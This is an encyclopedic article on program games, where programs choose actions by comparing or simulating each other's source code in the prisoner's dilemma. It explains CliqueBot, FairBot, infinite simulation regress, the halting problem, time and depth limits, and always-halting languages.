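# Programs that choose by reading and running each other's source code: simulation, infinite regress and termination

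## Games played by programs that can read each other

In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the source code of the others, and its output becomes its player's action. The payoffs come from an ordinary game, called the base game. Because a program can make its action depend on its opponent's code, agreements that would fail in the base game can hold in the program game. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, drawing on computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what programs can and cannot compute. Much of the difficulty lies in predicting what another program will do, because the obvious method is to run it, and it may run the first program in turn.

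### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual base game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice. The standard payoffs, which follow Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, are these, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

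Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no others, because defection always yields one unit more than cooperation (3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if they defect). So two players who each reason correctly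 get 1 each, when both could have had 2.

Not everyone accepted this. Howard traces the opposing argument to Anatol Rapoport, who wrote in 1966 that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision. If so, the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and both should cooperate. This argument raises questions about free will and backwards causation, which Howard avoided by replacing the players with programs and assuming nothing about rationality.

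### Submitting a program instead of an action

Suppose the base game has players 1 to n, and player i's payoff is uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) when the players take actions a₁ to aₙ. In the program game, player i submits a program pᵢ, which reads the other programs and outputs an action aᵢ or probabilities over actions. The payoffs then follow from the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own.

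Two simple programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, whatever they read. If players could submit only these two, the game would be the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When other programs are available, the usual argument for defection no longer holds. That argument says defection gives a higher payoff if the opponent's action is fixed, but in a program game a player who submits a different program may change the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the new source code.

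Several people contributed to the idea, some of them independently. R. Preston McAfee's unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, includes a program that recognises itself and an application to the prisoner's dilemma. Howard found the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to be printed. He credits the underlying suggestion to Ken Binmore, who imagined players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such games in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its name. *Program equilibrium*, by Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it, though Howard himself says McAfee had the main result four years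 before he did.

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions that a machine can carry out and a file that a machine can read and compare with other files. The early work on program games uses the opponent's program only as a file.

### How a program can contain its own text

A program that compares its opponent with itself needs access to its own source code. Tennenholtz's programming language provides this through a keyword, MY PROGRAM. Programs in ordinary languages can get their own source code without such a keyword, although it is not obvious how. Pasting a program's full text into the program makes it longer, so the pasted copy no longer matches the whole program.

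The solution is to store part of the text as data and use it twice. A program that prints its own source code in this way is a quine, named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. In the language Python, one line is enough:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The quoted part is a template for the whole line. The final command prints the template with a quoted copy of the template inserted at the gap marked `%r`, which reproduces the line. Howard's self-recognising program, 37 lines of BASIC, works on the same principle. Each of its 18 working instructions appears a second time as data. The program checks the opponent's text line by line, first against the stored instructions and then against the same instructions in their data form.

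Behind these tricks stands a general result, Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable rule h with two inputs. The theorem guarantees a program e such that, for every input y,

e(y) = h(e, y).

By the recursion theorem, a programmer can write a rule that mentions "this program's own code" and be sure that some program obeys it. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the theorem to construct players for program games. Let h(x, y) be "cooperate" if x and y are the same text and "defect" otherwise. Comparing two texts always finishes, so h is computable, and the theorem supplies a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

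### CliqueBot

That program is CliqueBot (Howard called it MIRROR). Its whole strategy fits in two lines:

```
if opponent's code == own code: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy finds a match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If Column submits any other program instead, its text will differ from CliqueBot's, so Row's CliqueBot will defect. Column then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates.

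| Column's program against Row's CliqueBot | Row's action | Column's action | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperate | cooperate | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | defect | cooperate | 3, 0 |

Every deviation lowers Column's payoff by at least one unit. The same holds for Row, so the pair is a program equilibrium and the players cooperate in a game they play only once.

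Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. But CliqueBots outscore DefectBots in a mixed population. Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of each, in which every entrant plays every other once. Each DefectBot earns 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. A few CliqueBots that enter a population of DefectBots therefore earn as much as the residents do against DefectBots, and more against one another. A DefectBot that enters a population of CliqueBots earns only 1 per game, while the residents earn 2 from one another.

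Howard suggests that a program could look only for the subroutine its opponent uses to play the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine matches its own. The two programs could then differ in everything else they do. This answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma. Even if the whole programs are identical, the players' payoffs stay separate, and each would still prefer 3 to 2 if there were a way to get it.

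### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same device works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. To state how far, one needs the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's strategies of uᵢ).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1, because the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best response to defection earns 1.

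Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when each player receives at least their minimax payoff and the players can produce those payoffs in the base game using strategies that they randomise independently, if at all. Economists call results of this type folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that circulated before anyone published it.

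The proof builds one program text for all players to submit. The text lists each player's agreed strategy and, for every pair of players i and j, the strategy j should use to help hold i to the minimax payoff. When player j's copy runs, it compares the other submitted programs with its own text, one at a time. If player i's text differs, it plays j's part in punishing i. If all the texts match, it looks up j's player number and plays j's agreed strategy. When everyone submits this text, everyone gets the agreed payoffs. If one player submits anything else, the others punish that player, who then gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the agreed one. With two players, no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff, because each player can submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays the mixed strategy that guarantees it.

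The agreement need not be fair. Suppose the text has Row always cooperate and Column defect a quarter of the time. Row then expects 1.5 and Column 2.25. Row would like better terms, but any other program earns Row at most 1. In a repeated game, players enforce such deals by punishing deviations in later rounds. Here the programs can punish a deviation in the same round, because they detect it in the text before anyone acts.

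Tennenholtz's language has assignments, if-then-else statements, tests of equality and a command that plays an action. It has no loops and no command that runs another program, and every branch must end in an action. Every program therefore halts, meaning that it finishes and outputs an action, so the proof does not have to establish this separately. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains the restriction as a way to avoid infinite regression, in which each program simulates the other and neither halts. Tennenholtz notes that a richer language would need a requirement that each program reach an action whatever the other programs are. He calls this straightforward, which is true for programs that only compare texts. The restriction also prevents his programs from learning anything about two submitted texts except whether they are the same.

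### One changed comment

Suppose two programmers both submit CliqueBot, but one adds a comment, which the computer ignores. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each, although both players wanted to cooperate and wrote the same rule. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, gives two more examples: an extra space, and a version that reads "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria of this kind extremely fragile.

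The programs in the folk theorem have the same weakness with more players. If player 1's copy contains a typing error, all the other programs punish player 1. Player 1's program punishes player 2, because player 2's text differs from its own.

Oesterheld acknowledges that none of this matters if the players can talk beforehand, since one can send the other the file. Problems arise when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and the programs do more than play one small game.

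One reply is to give a program a list of approved opponents and have it cooperate with any program on the list. Howard points out that two different programs can be written to recognise each other in this way, even if neither recognises itself. However, if the list includes a program that defects in return, the player who approved it gets 0. A finite list also covers only the programs that its author thought of.

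Nakayama replaces the list with a family of programs. His "kin-recognition player" cooperates with every program in the family, which can be infinite as long as a fixed procedure can decide membership in finitely many steps. The family might consist of one original program and all the versions made by systematically adding redundant instructions to it. Every member cooperates with every other, so redundant instructions of the expected kind no longer prevent cooperation.

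Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so there is always a program outside the family that behaves exactly like its members. Nakayama shows that such a program cooperates with every member, but the members classify it as a stranger and defect. Under the standard payoffs it gets 0 and they get 3, so it does worse than a DefectBot would. Two separate families of kin-recognisers also defect against each other, and Rice's theorem rules out the natural fix, a program that cooperates with every kin-recogniser, whatever its family.

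Another approach is to cooperate with any program that is similar enough to one's own. Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 in which each player sees only a single number for how similar the two are. This removes the need for an exact match, but the outcome then depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If the measure counts differences in the text, a player can copy the opponent's program, change "cooperate" to "defect", and pass as nearly identical while earning a payoff of 3. For the scheme to be stable, defection must count as a large difference and a comment as a small one, so the measure must already track behaviour. The players also need compatible thresholds. Oesterheld says in the interview that it is unclear how harshly to treat an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time.

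Both replies are attempts to work out from a program's text what the program does. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly aims for cooperation with any similar enough implementation of the same algorithm, regardless of coding style or comments. Its program searches for a proof to achieve this. Cooper and colleagues want two programs that act the same to receive the same treatment. Filan observes that even this standard would not make the two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, because they behave differently. Each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. To cooperate, the players would have to submit something other than CliqueBot.

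Rice's theorem rules out a general test of what a program does on every input, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only the opponent's action in this one game. A program can try to find that out by running the opponent's code with its own code as the input. Howard considered this design before he turned to self-recognition. He saw that if the opponent does the same, both programs run forever.

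## Why two programs that simulate each other never finish

The design that Howard considered and set aside is a version of FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it finds that the opponent cooperates with it. Versions of FairBot differ in how they find out. The naive version runs the opponent's code, or simulates it, and copies the answer:

```
naive FairBot, given the opponent's code:
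    answer = output of the opponent's code when run on naive FairBot's code
    play answer
```

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares this idea to an instantaneous form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's previous move in a repeated game.

Naive FairBot works well against the programs described so far. It runs CooperateBot, gets "cooperate" and cooperates, so each player earns 2. It runs DefectBot and defects, so each earns 1. CliqueBot defects against it, so naive FairBot defects too. As long as the programs use no random numbers, the opponent's real run gives the same output as the simulated one, so naive FairBot never earns the 0 that comes from cooperating with a defector.

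### Two copies, call by call

Now let A and B both be naive FairBot, and write A(B) for a run of A with B's code as its input.

1. A(B) starts. Its first instruction needs the output of B(A), so A(B) pauses while B(A) runs inside it.
2. B(A) starts. Its first instruction needs the output of A(B), so B(A) pauses while a new A(B) runs inside it.
3. The new A(B) is the same computation as in step 1, with the same program and the same input. It starts another B(A), and so on.

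The runs form an endless chain, called the regress, and none of them ever reaches the line "play answer". On a real computer, every paused run takes up memory, so the programs eventually crash without having taken an action.

Counting steps shows that a faster machine would not help. Let t(A, B) be the number of steps that A(B) takes. A(B) contains a complete run of B(A) and at least one further step, and the same holds with the programs exchanged:

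t(A, B) ≥ t(B, A) + 1 and t(B, A) ≥ t(A, B) + 1.

Together these give t(A, B) ≥ t(A, B) + 2, which no finite number satisfies. The argument applies to any two programs that each wait for a complete run of the other on their own code before acting, whatever they do with the result. If either program acts without waiting, both halt.

Each program's action depends on the other's text, and the players fix both texts before either program runs, so the rules of the game are not circular. The circularity comes from the method that naive FairBot uses, since CliqueBot receives the same input and halts.

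### Outcomes that satisfy both rules

An outcome is consistent if its pair of actions satisfies both programs' rules at once. Someone who reads the code of two naive FairBots can see that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, since either way each program would be copying the other. Whether a consistent outcome exists doesn't determine whether the computation ends.

To see the difference, take a second program, ContraryBot, which simulates the opponent and does the opposite of what it predicts.

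| Row's program | Column's program | Consistent outcomes (Row, Column) | Does simulation halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive FairBot | CooperateBot | cooperate, cooperate | yes |
| naive FairBot | DefectBot | defect, defect | yes |
| naive FairBot | naive FairBot | both cooperate, or both defect | no |
| ContraryBot | ContraryBot | one cooperates and the other defects (two ways) | no |
| naive FairBot | ContraryBot | none | no |

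The last three pairs produce the same endless chain of calls, but for different underlying reasons. Two FairBots have two consistent outcomes, and their rules give no reason to choose one over the other. Two ContraryBots also have two, but both require the bots to act differently from each other. If the bots are exact copies without random numbers or player numbers, they receive the same input and must output the same action, so they could reach neither outcome even without the regress.

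FairBot against ContraryBot is the hardest case, because replacing simulation with a better method of prediction cannot solve it. FairBot takes the action it predicts its opponent will take, and ContraryBot takes a different one. If both programs halted and both predictions were right, their actions would have to be the same and also different, which is impossible. So whatever method they use, at least one of them must run forever or act on a wrong prediction.

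ContraryBot's rule makes sense in some games, though it looks perverse in the prisoner's dilemma, where it means cooperating with defectors. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the second player would like to predict the first player's choice and do the opposite.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) discuss an earlier proposal to work out what such programs do by searching for consistent outcomes, which they call fixed points. They object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the search is not an algorithm for playing the game.

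### Halting against oneself is not enough

A programmer who knows about the regress might combine FairBot with CliqueBot:

```
if opponent's code == own code: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent on own code and copy its answer
```

This program cooperates with an exact copy of itself without simulating anything, and it treats CooperateBot and DefectBot as naive FairBot does. A tournament could use a simple entry rule based on this design, requiring every program to halt against its own copy. That rule would be enough to ensure that every match ends if any two programs that met it also halted against each other.

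Two programs that each halt against a copy of themselves need not halt against each other. Let A be the program above and let B be the same program with one extra comment. A halts against A, and B halts against B. But because their texts differ, A(B) runs B(A), which runs A(B), and so on without end. An added comment lowers each player's payoff by one unit when both programs are CliqueBots, but here it prevents both players from ever choosing an action.

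The entry rule also fails if the programs cannot read each other's text and can only run each other. Consider a program R that flips a coin. On heads it cooperates. On tails it runs the opponent against R, over and over, until one of those runs ends in cooperation, and then it cooperates. Let h be the probability that R halts against its own copy. Whenever R halts it cooperates, so on tails one simulation that halts is enough:

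h = ½ + ½h, which gives h = 1.

So R halts against itself with probability one, after an average of two runs, including the original. DefectBot halts against itself immediately. But when R plays DefectBot, R halts only on heads; on tails it runs forever, because DefectBot never cooperates.

Whether a program halts thus depends on its opponent, and a test against one opponent may say little about the next.

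### Why a program cannot screen its opponents

Another idea is to examine the opponent's code first and simulate it only if the simulation will end. But no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. This is known as the halting problem, and it goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

A player needs less than that. It would be enough to know whether the opponent halts on one particular input, the player's own code. Even this is impossible in general. Suppose a program P contains a routine, Screen, that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given opponent halts on P's code. Another programmer can then write a program T that does the following when it receives P's code:

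```
run Screen on T's own code
if the result is "halts": loop forever
if the result is "does not halt": cooperate
```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that T can use its own code in this way. T runs forever if Screen outputs "halts" and halts if Screen outputs "does not halt". Screen is wrong about T either way, so no such routine exists. A program like T would be unusual in everyday computing, but in a program game T receives P's source code, which includes the code T needs to run Screen.

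Rice's theorem extends the limit from halting to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others do not, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Cooperates when given P's code" is such a property. For any program m and input x, we can build an opponent that ignores P's code, runs m on x and then cooperates. This opponent cooperates with P exactly when m halts on x. A reliable test for cooperation with P would therefore solve the halting problem, even though it only has to predict a single action in a single game.

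Both theorems concern tests that must give the right answer for every program, so they leave considerable room for less demanding tests. If the opponent halts, running it will eventually show this, but while the opponent is still running, the program simulating it cannot in general tell whether waiting longer would help. A program can also choose to simulate only opponents that it can verify will halt, such as those whose text contains no loops and no calls to other programs, and treat all others as unknown.

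Tennenholtz's language applies this kind of restriction to everyone, since all of its programs halt. Such a language cannot have a command that runs any of its programs on any input, because a player could use that command to write naive FairBot, and two naive FairBots do not halt when they play each other. For richer languages, Tennenholtz requires that every program always reach an action, which also excludes naive FairBot. An organiser could not always check whether an arbitrary program meets this requirement.

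### What happens to a player whose program never answers

If the rules allow programs that may not halt, they must specify what a program earns when it doesn't halt. This choice affects which programs are in equilibrium and whether a player can profit by stalling. StallBot is a program that loops forever whatever it reads. The table gives the payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma, in the same order as the programs in each heading.

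| Rule for a program that never halts | naive FairBot against naive FairBot | StallBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the payoff undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Count it as defection | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Count it as cooperation | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Fortnow's payoffs, before discounting | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Admit only pairs that halt | not admitted | not admitted |

If a player's switch to StallBot has no defined payoff, nobody can tell whether the player gains by switching, or whether the original programs were in equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues mention that programs may fail to halt, and avoid the problem by studying algorithms that provably halt on every input.

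If the rules count a stalled program as a defector, StallBot earns 3 from CooperateBot, just as DefectBot does. Against naive FairBot it earns 1, because naive FairBot gets stuck simulating it and both count as defecting. StallBot does no better than DefectBot against either opponent. Two naive FairBots earn 1 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because if Column switches to CooperateBot, Row's naive FairBot halts and cooperates, and Column's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

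Counting a stalled program as a cooperator reverses this result. Naive FairBot's recorded action always matches the opponent's. If the opponent halts, naive FairBot copies it, and if the opponent stalls, naive FairBot stalls too and both are recorded as cooperating. No opponent can earn more than 2 against it, and two naive FairBots already earn 2 each, so they are in equilibrium. The convention determines which of the two consistent outcomes is recorded, which running the programs could not do. It does not make predictions correct, though. Naive FairBot and ContraryBot would both be recorded as cooperating, which breaks ContraryBot's rule.

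Fortnow allows arbitrary programs, but a player whose program never halts gets 0. If only one program halts, its player gets the best payoff that its action could have earned. Each player's payoff also shrinks slightly with every step of its own computation. Under the standard payoffs, StallBot always earns 0, while DefectBot earns at least 1 before the small reduction for time. A player therefore can't gain by stalling, but it can still hurt an opponent that simulates it without a limit, because that opponent never halts either and also gets 0.

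With this penalty in place, unlimited simulation can serve as a threat. Fortnow's example is a game in which two players each name an integer, the higher number wins 100, and equal numbers earn 50 each. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because some larger number always does better. Fortnow's program first checks whether the opponent's text matches the agreed program. If it does, the program outputs 1. Otherwise it runs the opponent and names the next integer up. Two copies of the agreed program therefore never simulate each other, and each earns almost 50. A player who submits anything else either names a number and loses to the next one, or stalls and gets zero. The threat works only because stalling earns zero. If the rules split the money between two stalled programs, a player could stall without losing any money.

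Tennenholtz also penalises players who submit badly formed programs, giving them less than any payoff in the base game. In his restricted language, a syntax check is enough to find these programs. In a language with loops, an organiser would sometimes have to establish that a program will never halt, and no general procedure can do that. Fortnow's payoffs have the same limitation, since they define a game that one can analyse but whose score nobody could always compute. Real tournaments use a deadline instead.

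Admitting only programs that halt against each other prevents stalling, but it makes the programs available to one player depend on what the other submits. It is also unclear which program to exclude. Two naive FairBots never halt against each other, but each would halt against CooperateBot, so neither alone is at fault. An organiser can only reject the pair, even though this is the pairing in which two fair-minded players most want a result.

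### Can any program respond perfectly to every other?

Several economists argued for a deeper limit than the failure of naive FairBot, which might be a defect of one crude design. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, wrote that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently and to exploit their mistakes. He compared a theory without this ability to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he would have won if the others had played properly.

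Neither program discussed above meets Binmore's standard. Naive FairBot earns 2 from CooperateBot but could have earned 3 by defecting. CliqueBot earns 3 from CooperateBot but only 1 from naive FairBot, which would have cooperated if CliqueBot had. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Anderlini (1990) proved in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Matching pennies shows the problem, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always the best reply. Suppose Row wins when the coins match and has a program M that always halts and always matches. Column can submit a program that runs M on Column's own code and plays the opposite side. Since M halts, Column's program also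 halts and the coins differ, so M cannot exist.

Column wins by using this program, and Anderlini's result still holds when all the machines are economic optimisers, so the program is not just a trick designed to make M fail. Anderlini interprets the result as showing that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

This conclusion depends on requiring M to halt. Without that requirement, an arbitrary rule about programs that never finish can decide who wins. Suppose any program that never finishes counts as showing heads, whichever player submitted it. Row can then simulate Column and copy the answer. If Column's program never finishes, neither does Row's, and both show heads. Row always wins, and Column has no program that responds perfectly to every opponent. If an unfinished program instead counts as heads for Row and tails for Column, Column has the perfect program,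 which simulates Row and does the opposite.

A similar limit applies to choosing a program in the prisoner's dilemma, and proving it requires no theorem about computation. Only an exact copy of CliqueBot earns 2 against CliqueBot, and if a comment is added to CliqueBot, only an exact copy of that new version earns 2 against it. No text is identical to both, so no program does best against every opponent, even when all of them halt. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles in looking for an optimal program within a narrower class, and they compare these with the results of Anderlini and Canning.

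Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, finds that rational play is possible on many domains, where a domain is a collection of games and opposing algorithms. However, each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them, which supports the sceptics. Canning also provides the best reply to them. If the games belong to a natural class of solvable ones and the opponents use rational algorithms, a player can act rationally and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning reaches this more hopeful result than Anderlini's on optimising machines by restricting the games as well as the opponents.

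On this view, a player needs a program that does well against the programs it will actually meet. Program equilibrium requires even less, since the other programs stay fixed, and two CliqueBots achieve it without predicting anything. The reply seems right, because the impossibility results rule out a universal best responder, which cooperation does not require. But it depends on the players knowing something about which programs they will meet. People who write their programs separately may not know this, and a program cannot always verify it from the opponent's code.

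How much a program has to assume about its opponents therefore matters more than whether it can handle all of them. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. Naive FairBot follows its rule correctly against any deterministic program that halts when given naive FairBot's code, however that program is written. A copy of naive FairBot does not halt on that input. For two copies to finish, some call in the chain of simulations has to return an answer without making another call.

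## Stopping the simulation at a fixed limit

The simplest way to make some call return is to limit the simulation. Every real computer imposes a limit anyway, and contests set deadlines. Filan recalls one that disqualified any program that ran for too long. A program that stops simulating after a fixed number of steps halts against every opponent, including StallBot, and its author doesn't need to work out beforehand which opponents halt. The author only has to choose a default action for the program to play if it reaches the limit without an answer.

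### A limit on steps

```
FairBot with step limit s:
    run the opponent on own code for at most s steps
    if the run produced an action: play that action
    otherwise: play the default action
```

When one copy simulates another, the simulation never reaches an answer, and raising s only delays the cutoff. The inner copy needs s steps for its own simulation and a few more to respond, but the outer copy always stops it after s. As with naive FairBot, a run that ends cannot contain a complete copy of itself and still have a step left to act.

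Two copies therefore always play the default action. If the default is defection, each earns 1, and Column could again gain by switching to CooperateBot. If the default is cooperation, each earns 2, but Column can do better with this program:

```
do nothing for s steps
defect
```

FairBot's simulation reaches the limit, FairBot cooperates, and Column gets 3. Raising the limit only makes Column's stalling program wait longer. A contest deadline doesn't help either, because the stalling program can meet any deadline that FairBot can. FairBot needs at least s + 1 steps, s for the simulation and one to act, and the stalling program needs no more than that.

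The table gives FairBot's payoff first.

| Opponent | FairBot defaults to defection | FairBot defaults to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| exact copy | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| stalls for s steps, then defects | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| stalls for s steps, then cooperates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which a FairBot that defaults to defection treats a slow but cooperative opponent as a defector.

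When two FairBots have very different limits, the one with the shorter limit times out first and plays its default action. The other is still simulating, so it detects that action and copies it. The first program's default therefore decides the outcome for both, and unequal computing power can help both players if that default is cooperation.

### A limit on depth

A program can also limit the depth of nested simulations instead of the number of steps. FairBot-0 cooperates whatever it reads. For k ≥ 1, FairBot-k runs the opponent on the code of FairBot-(k−1) and copies the answer. So FairBot-1 copies what the opponent does against FairBot-0, and FairBot-2 copies what the opponent does against FairBot-1.

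Write c(i, j) for the action of FairBot-i against FairBot-j. The definition gives

c(0, j) = cooperate, and c(i, j) = c(j, i − 1) for i ≥ 1.

Each simulation lowers the sum of the two numbers by one, so the chain must end. For two copies of FairBot-2:

c(2, 2) = c(2, 1) = c(1, 1) = c(1, 0) = c(0, 0) = cooperate.

In general, two copies of FairBot-k cooperate after 2k simulations, which is the best result a fixed limit achieves. Unlike CliqueBot, these programs don't compare texts, so FairBot-5 and FairBot-8 also cooperate with each other, as do versions that strangers have written in different styles. FairBot-k also cooperates with naive FairBot, because only one of the two programs needs to count down. Every FairBot above level 0 defects against DefectBot. However, a depth limit doesn't stop a simulation of StallBot, so a careful author would also add a step limit and would have to choose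 a default for that too.

FairBot-k has a different weakness:

```
if opponent's code == FairBot-k: defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

FairBot-k runs this program on FairBot-(k−1), gets "cooperate" and cooperates. In the actual game, the program reads FairBot-k's source code, defects and earns 3. Such a program exists for every k, so two copies of FairBot-k are never in equilibrium. FairBot-k tests the opponent only against FairBot-(k−1), so no simulation shows how the opponent treats FairBot-k. The last round of a repeated game has the same weakness, because there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

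This weakness would remain even if the programs could not compare texts. Suppose Column uses the same design but puts DefectBot at the bottom instead of CooperateBot. At level 1, Column's program runs the opponent on DefectBot and copies the answer. FairBot-1 defects against DefectBot, so Column's program defects against FairBot-1. But FairBot-1 decides by running Column's program on FairBot-0. FairBot-0 cooperates even with DefectBot, so Column's program cooperates in that run, and FairBot-1 copies it. Column earns 3 and Row 0, and the same happens whenever the two programs have equal depth. If the depths differ, the bottom level of the shallower program determines both moves, just as the shorter step limit does.

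In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a way to make the top level harder to exploit, in which the player draws a level at random and submits the program for that level. Suppose Row draws from levels 0 to K with equal probability. If Column's program defects when it reads FairBot-3, Column gains 1 when Row has drawn 3, but loses 2 when Row has drawn 4, because FairBot-4 simulates that encounter and defects in response. Defecting is therefore a net loss at every level except K, which has no level above it. Defecting only at K raises Column's average payoff by 1/(K + 1), which is 0.01 with a hundred levels and stays above zero for any finite K.

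### Languages in which every program halts

An organiser can instead restrict the programming language so that every program halts, as Tennenholtz did. Such a language cannot include a command that runs any given program, because two copies of naive FairBot would then simulate each other forever. A diagonal argument shows that no program in the language can compute every program's output by another method either.

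Suppose every program in the language halts, and one of them, E, takes a program's code x and an input y and outputs whatever x outputs on y. If the language can add 1, it also contains the program

d(x) = E(x, x) + 1.

Let D be the code of d, and run d on D:

d(D) = E(D, D) + 1 = d(D) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so the evaluator E cannot exist. Ding and Zhang (2024) give this proof in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* and note that it applies to any class of always-halting programs that can express something like "+1". In a game, "play the opposite action" serves the same purpose, and running d on its own code then amounts to ContraryBot playing against its own copy. The proof assumes nothing about how E works, so it also rules out an evaluator that predicts outputs without simulating anything. However, it only rules out evaluators written in the same language as the programs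 they evaluate, and a Python program, for example, can run all of Tennenholtz's programs.

A well-known exception is System Fω, a language in which every program halts. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, wrote an interpreter for System Fω in System Fω itself. Every expression in the language has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and the language rejects any program whose types do not fit together. The program d uses x both as a program and as the input to that program. Érdi (2015) explains in slides on the result, also titled *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, that d and its code can each have a valid type while d applied to its code has none. The language therefore rejects the step that would produce the contradiction.

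Their interpreter also does less than E would. In Érdi's example, it turns the text "3 + 5" back into the expression 3 + 5, and the language then does the addition. An evaluator that returned results as data would output the text "8". In the simplest version, the stored program has a marker at each place where it applies a function, which keeps it from running. The interpreter restores the program by replacing every marker with a function that returns its input unchanged. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, argues that the definition is too loose, since it admits an interpreter for practically any always-halting language that can encode numbers and pairs.

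The exception seems to offer little help in program games, where programs receive the opponent's code as text. Ding and Zhang show that the contradiction returns if all programs are represented as data of a single type, such as text, and the interpreter has to check for type errors itself. Their proof also assumes an operation that joins a program's code to its input. Whether an always-halting language can have a self-evaluator depends on how one defines an evaluator and represents programs. Verkleij's master's thesis finds that a self-evaluator is possible for one such language.

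A language in which every program halts can still run its own programs for a limited number of steps. Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, built an evaluator that does this for System T, a small language of this kind. The evaluator takes an extra number, called fuel, and gives the right result whenever the fuel is at least the number of steps needed. But no System T program can take the code of an arbitrary System T program and compute enough fuel to run it. If one could, combining it with the evaluator would give an evaluator that needs no fuel, and Bauer had proved that System T cannot contain one for programs encoded as numbers. So players restricted to System T could write a FairBot with a step limit, but not one that always sets a high enough limit.

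An organiser can allow some unlimited simulation and still ensure that every program halts by arranging the programs in layers. Programs in layer 0 run no others, and programs in each higher layer may run any program in a lower one. Every simulation then moves down at least one layer, so the chain must end. A layer-1 FairBot can run any layer-0 program and copy its action, while the layer-0 program can read FairBot's text but cannot run it. Two programs in the same layer cannot run each other, so they must compare texts or use a default. If both players want to simulate, they have to agree on who gets the higher layer, and in a symmetric game neither has a better claim to it.

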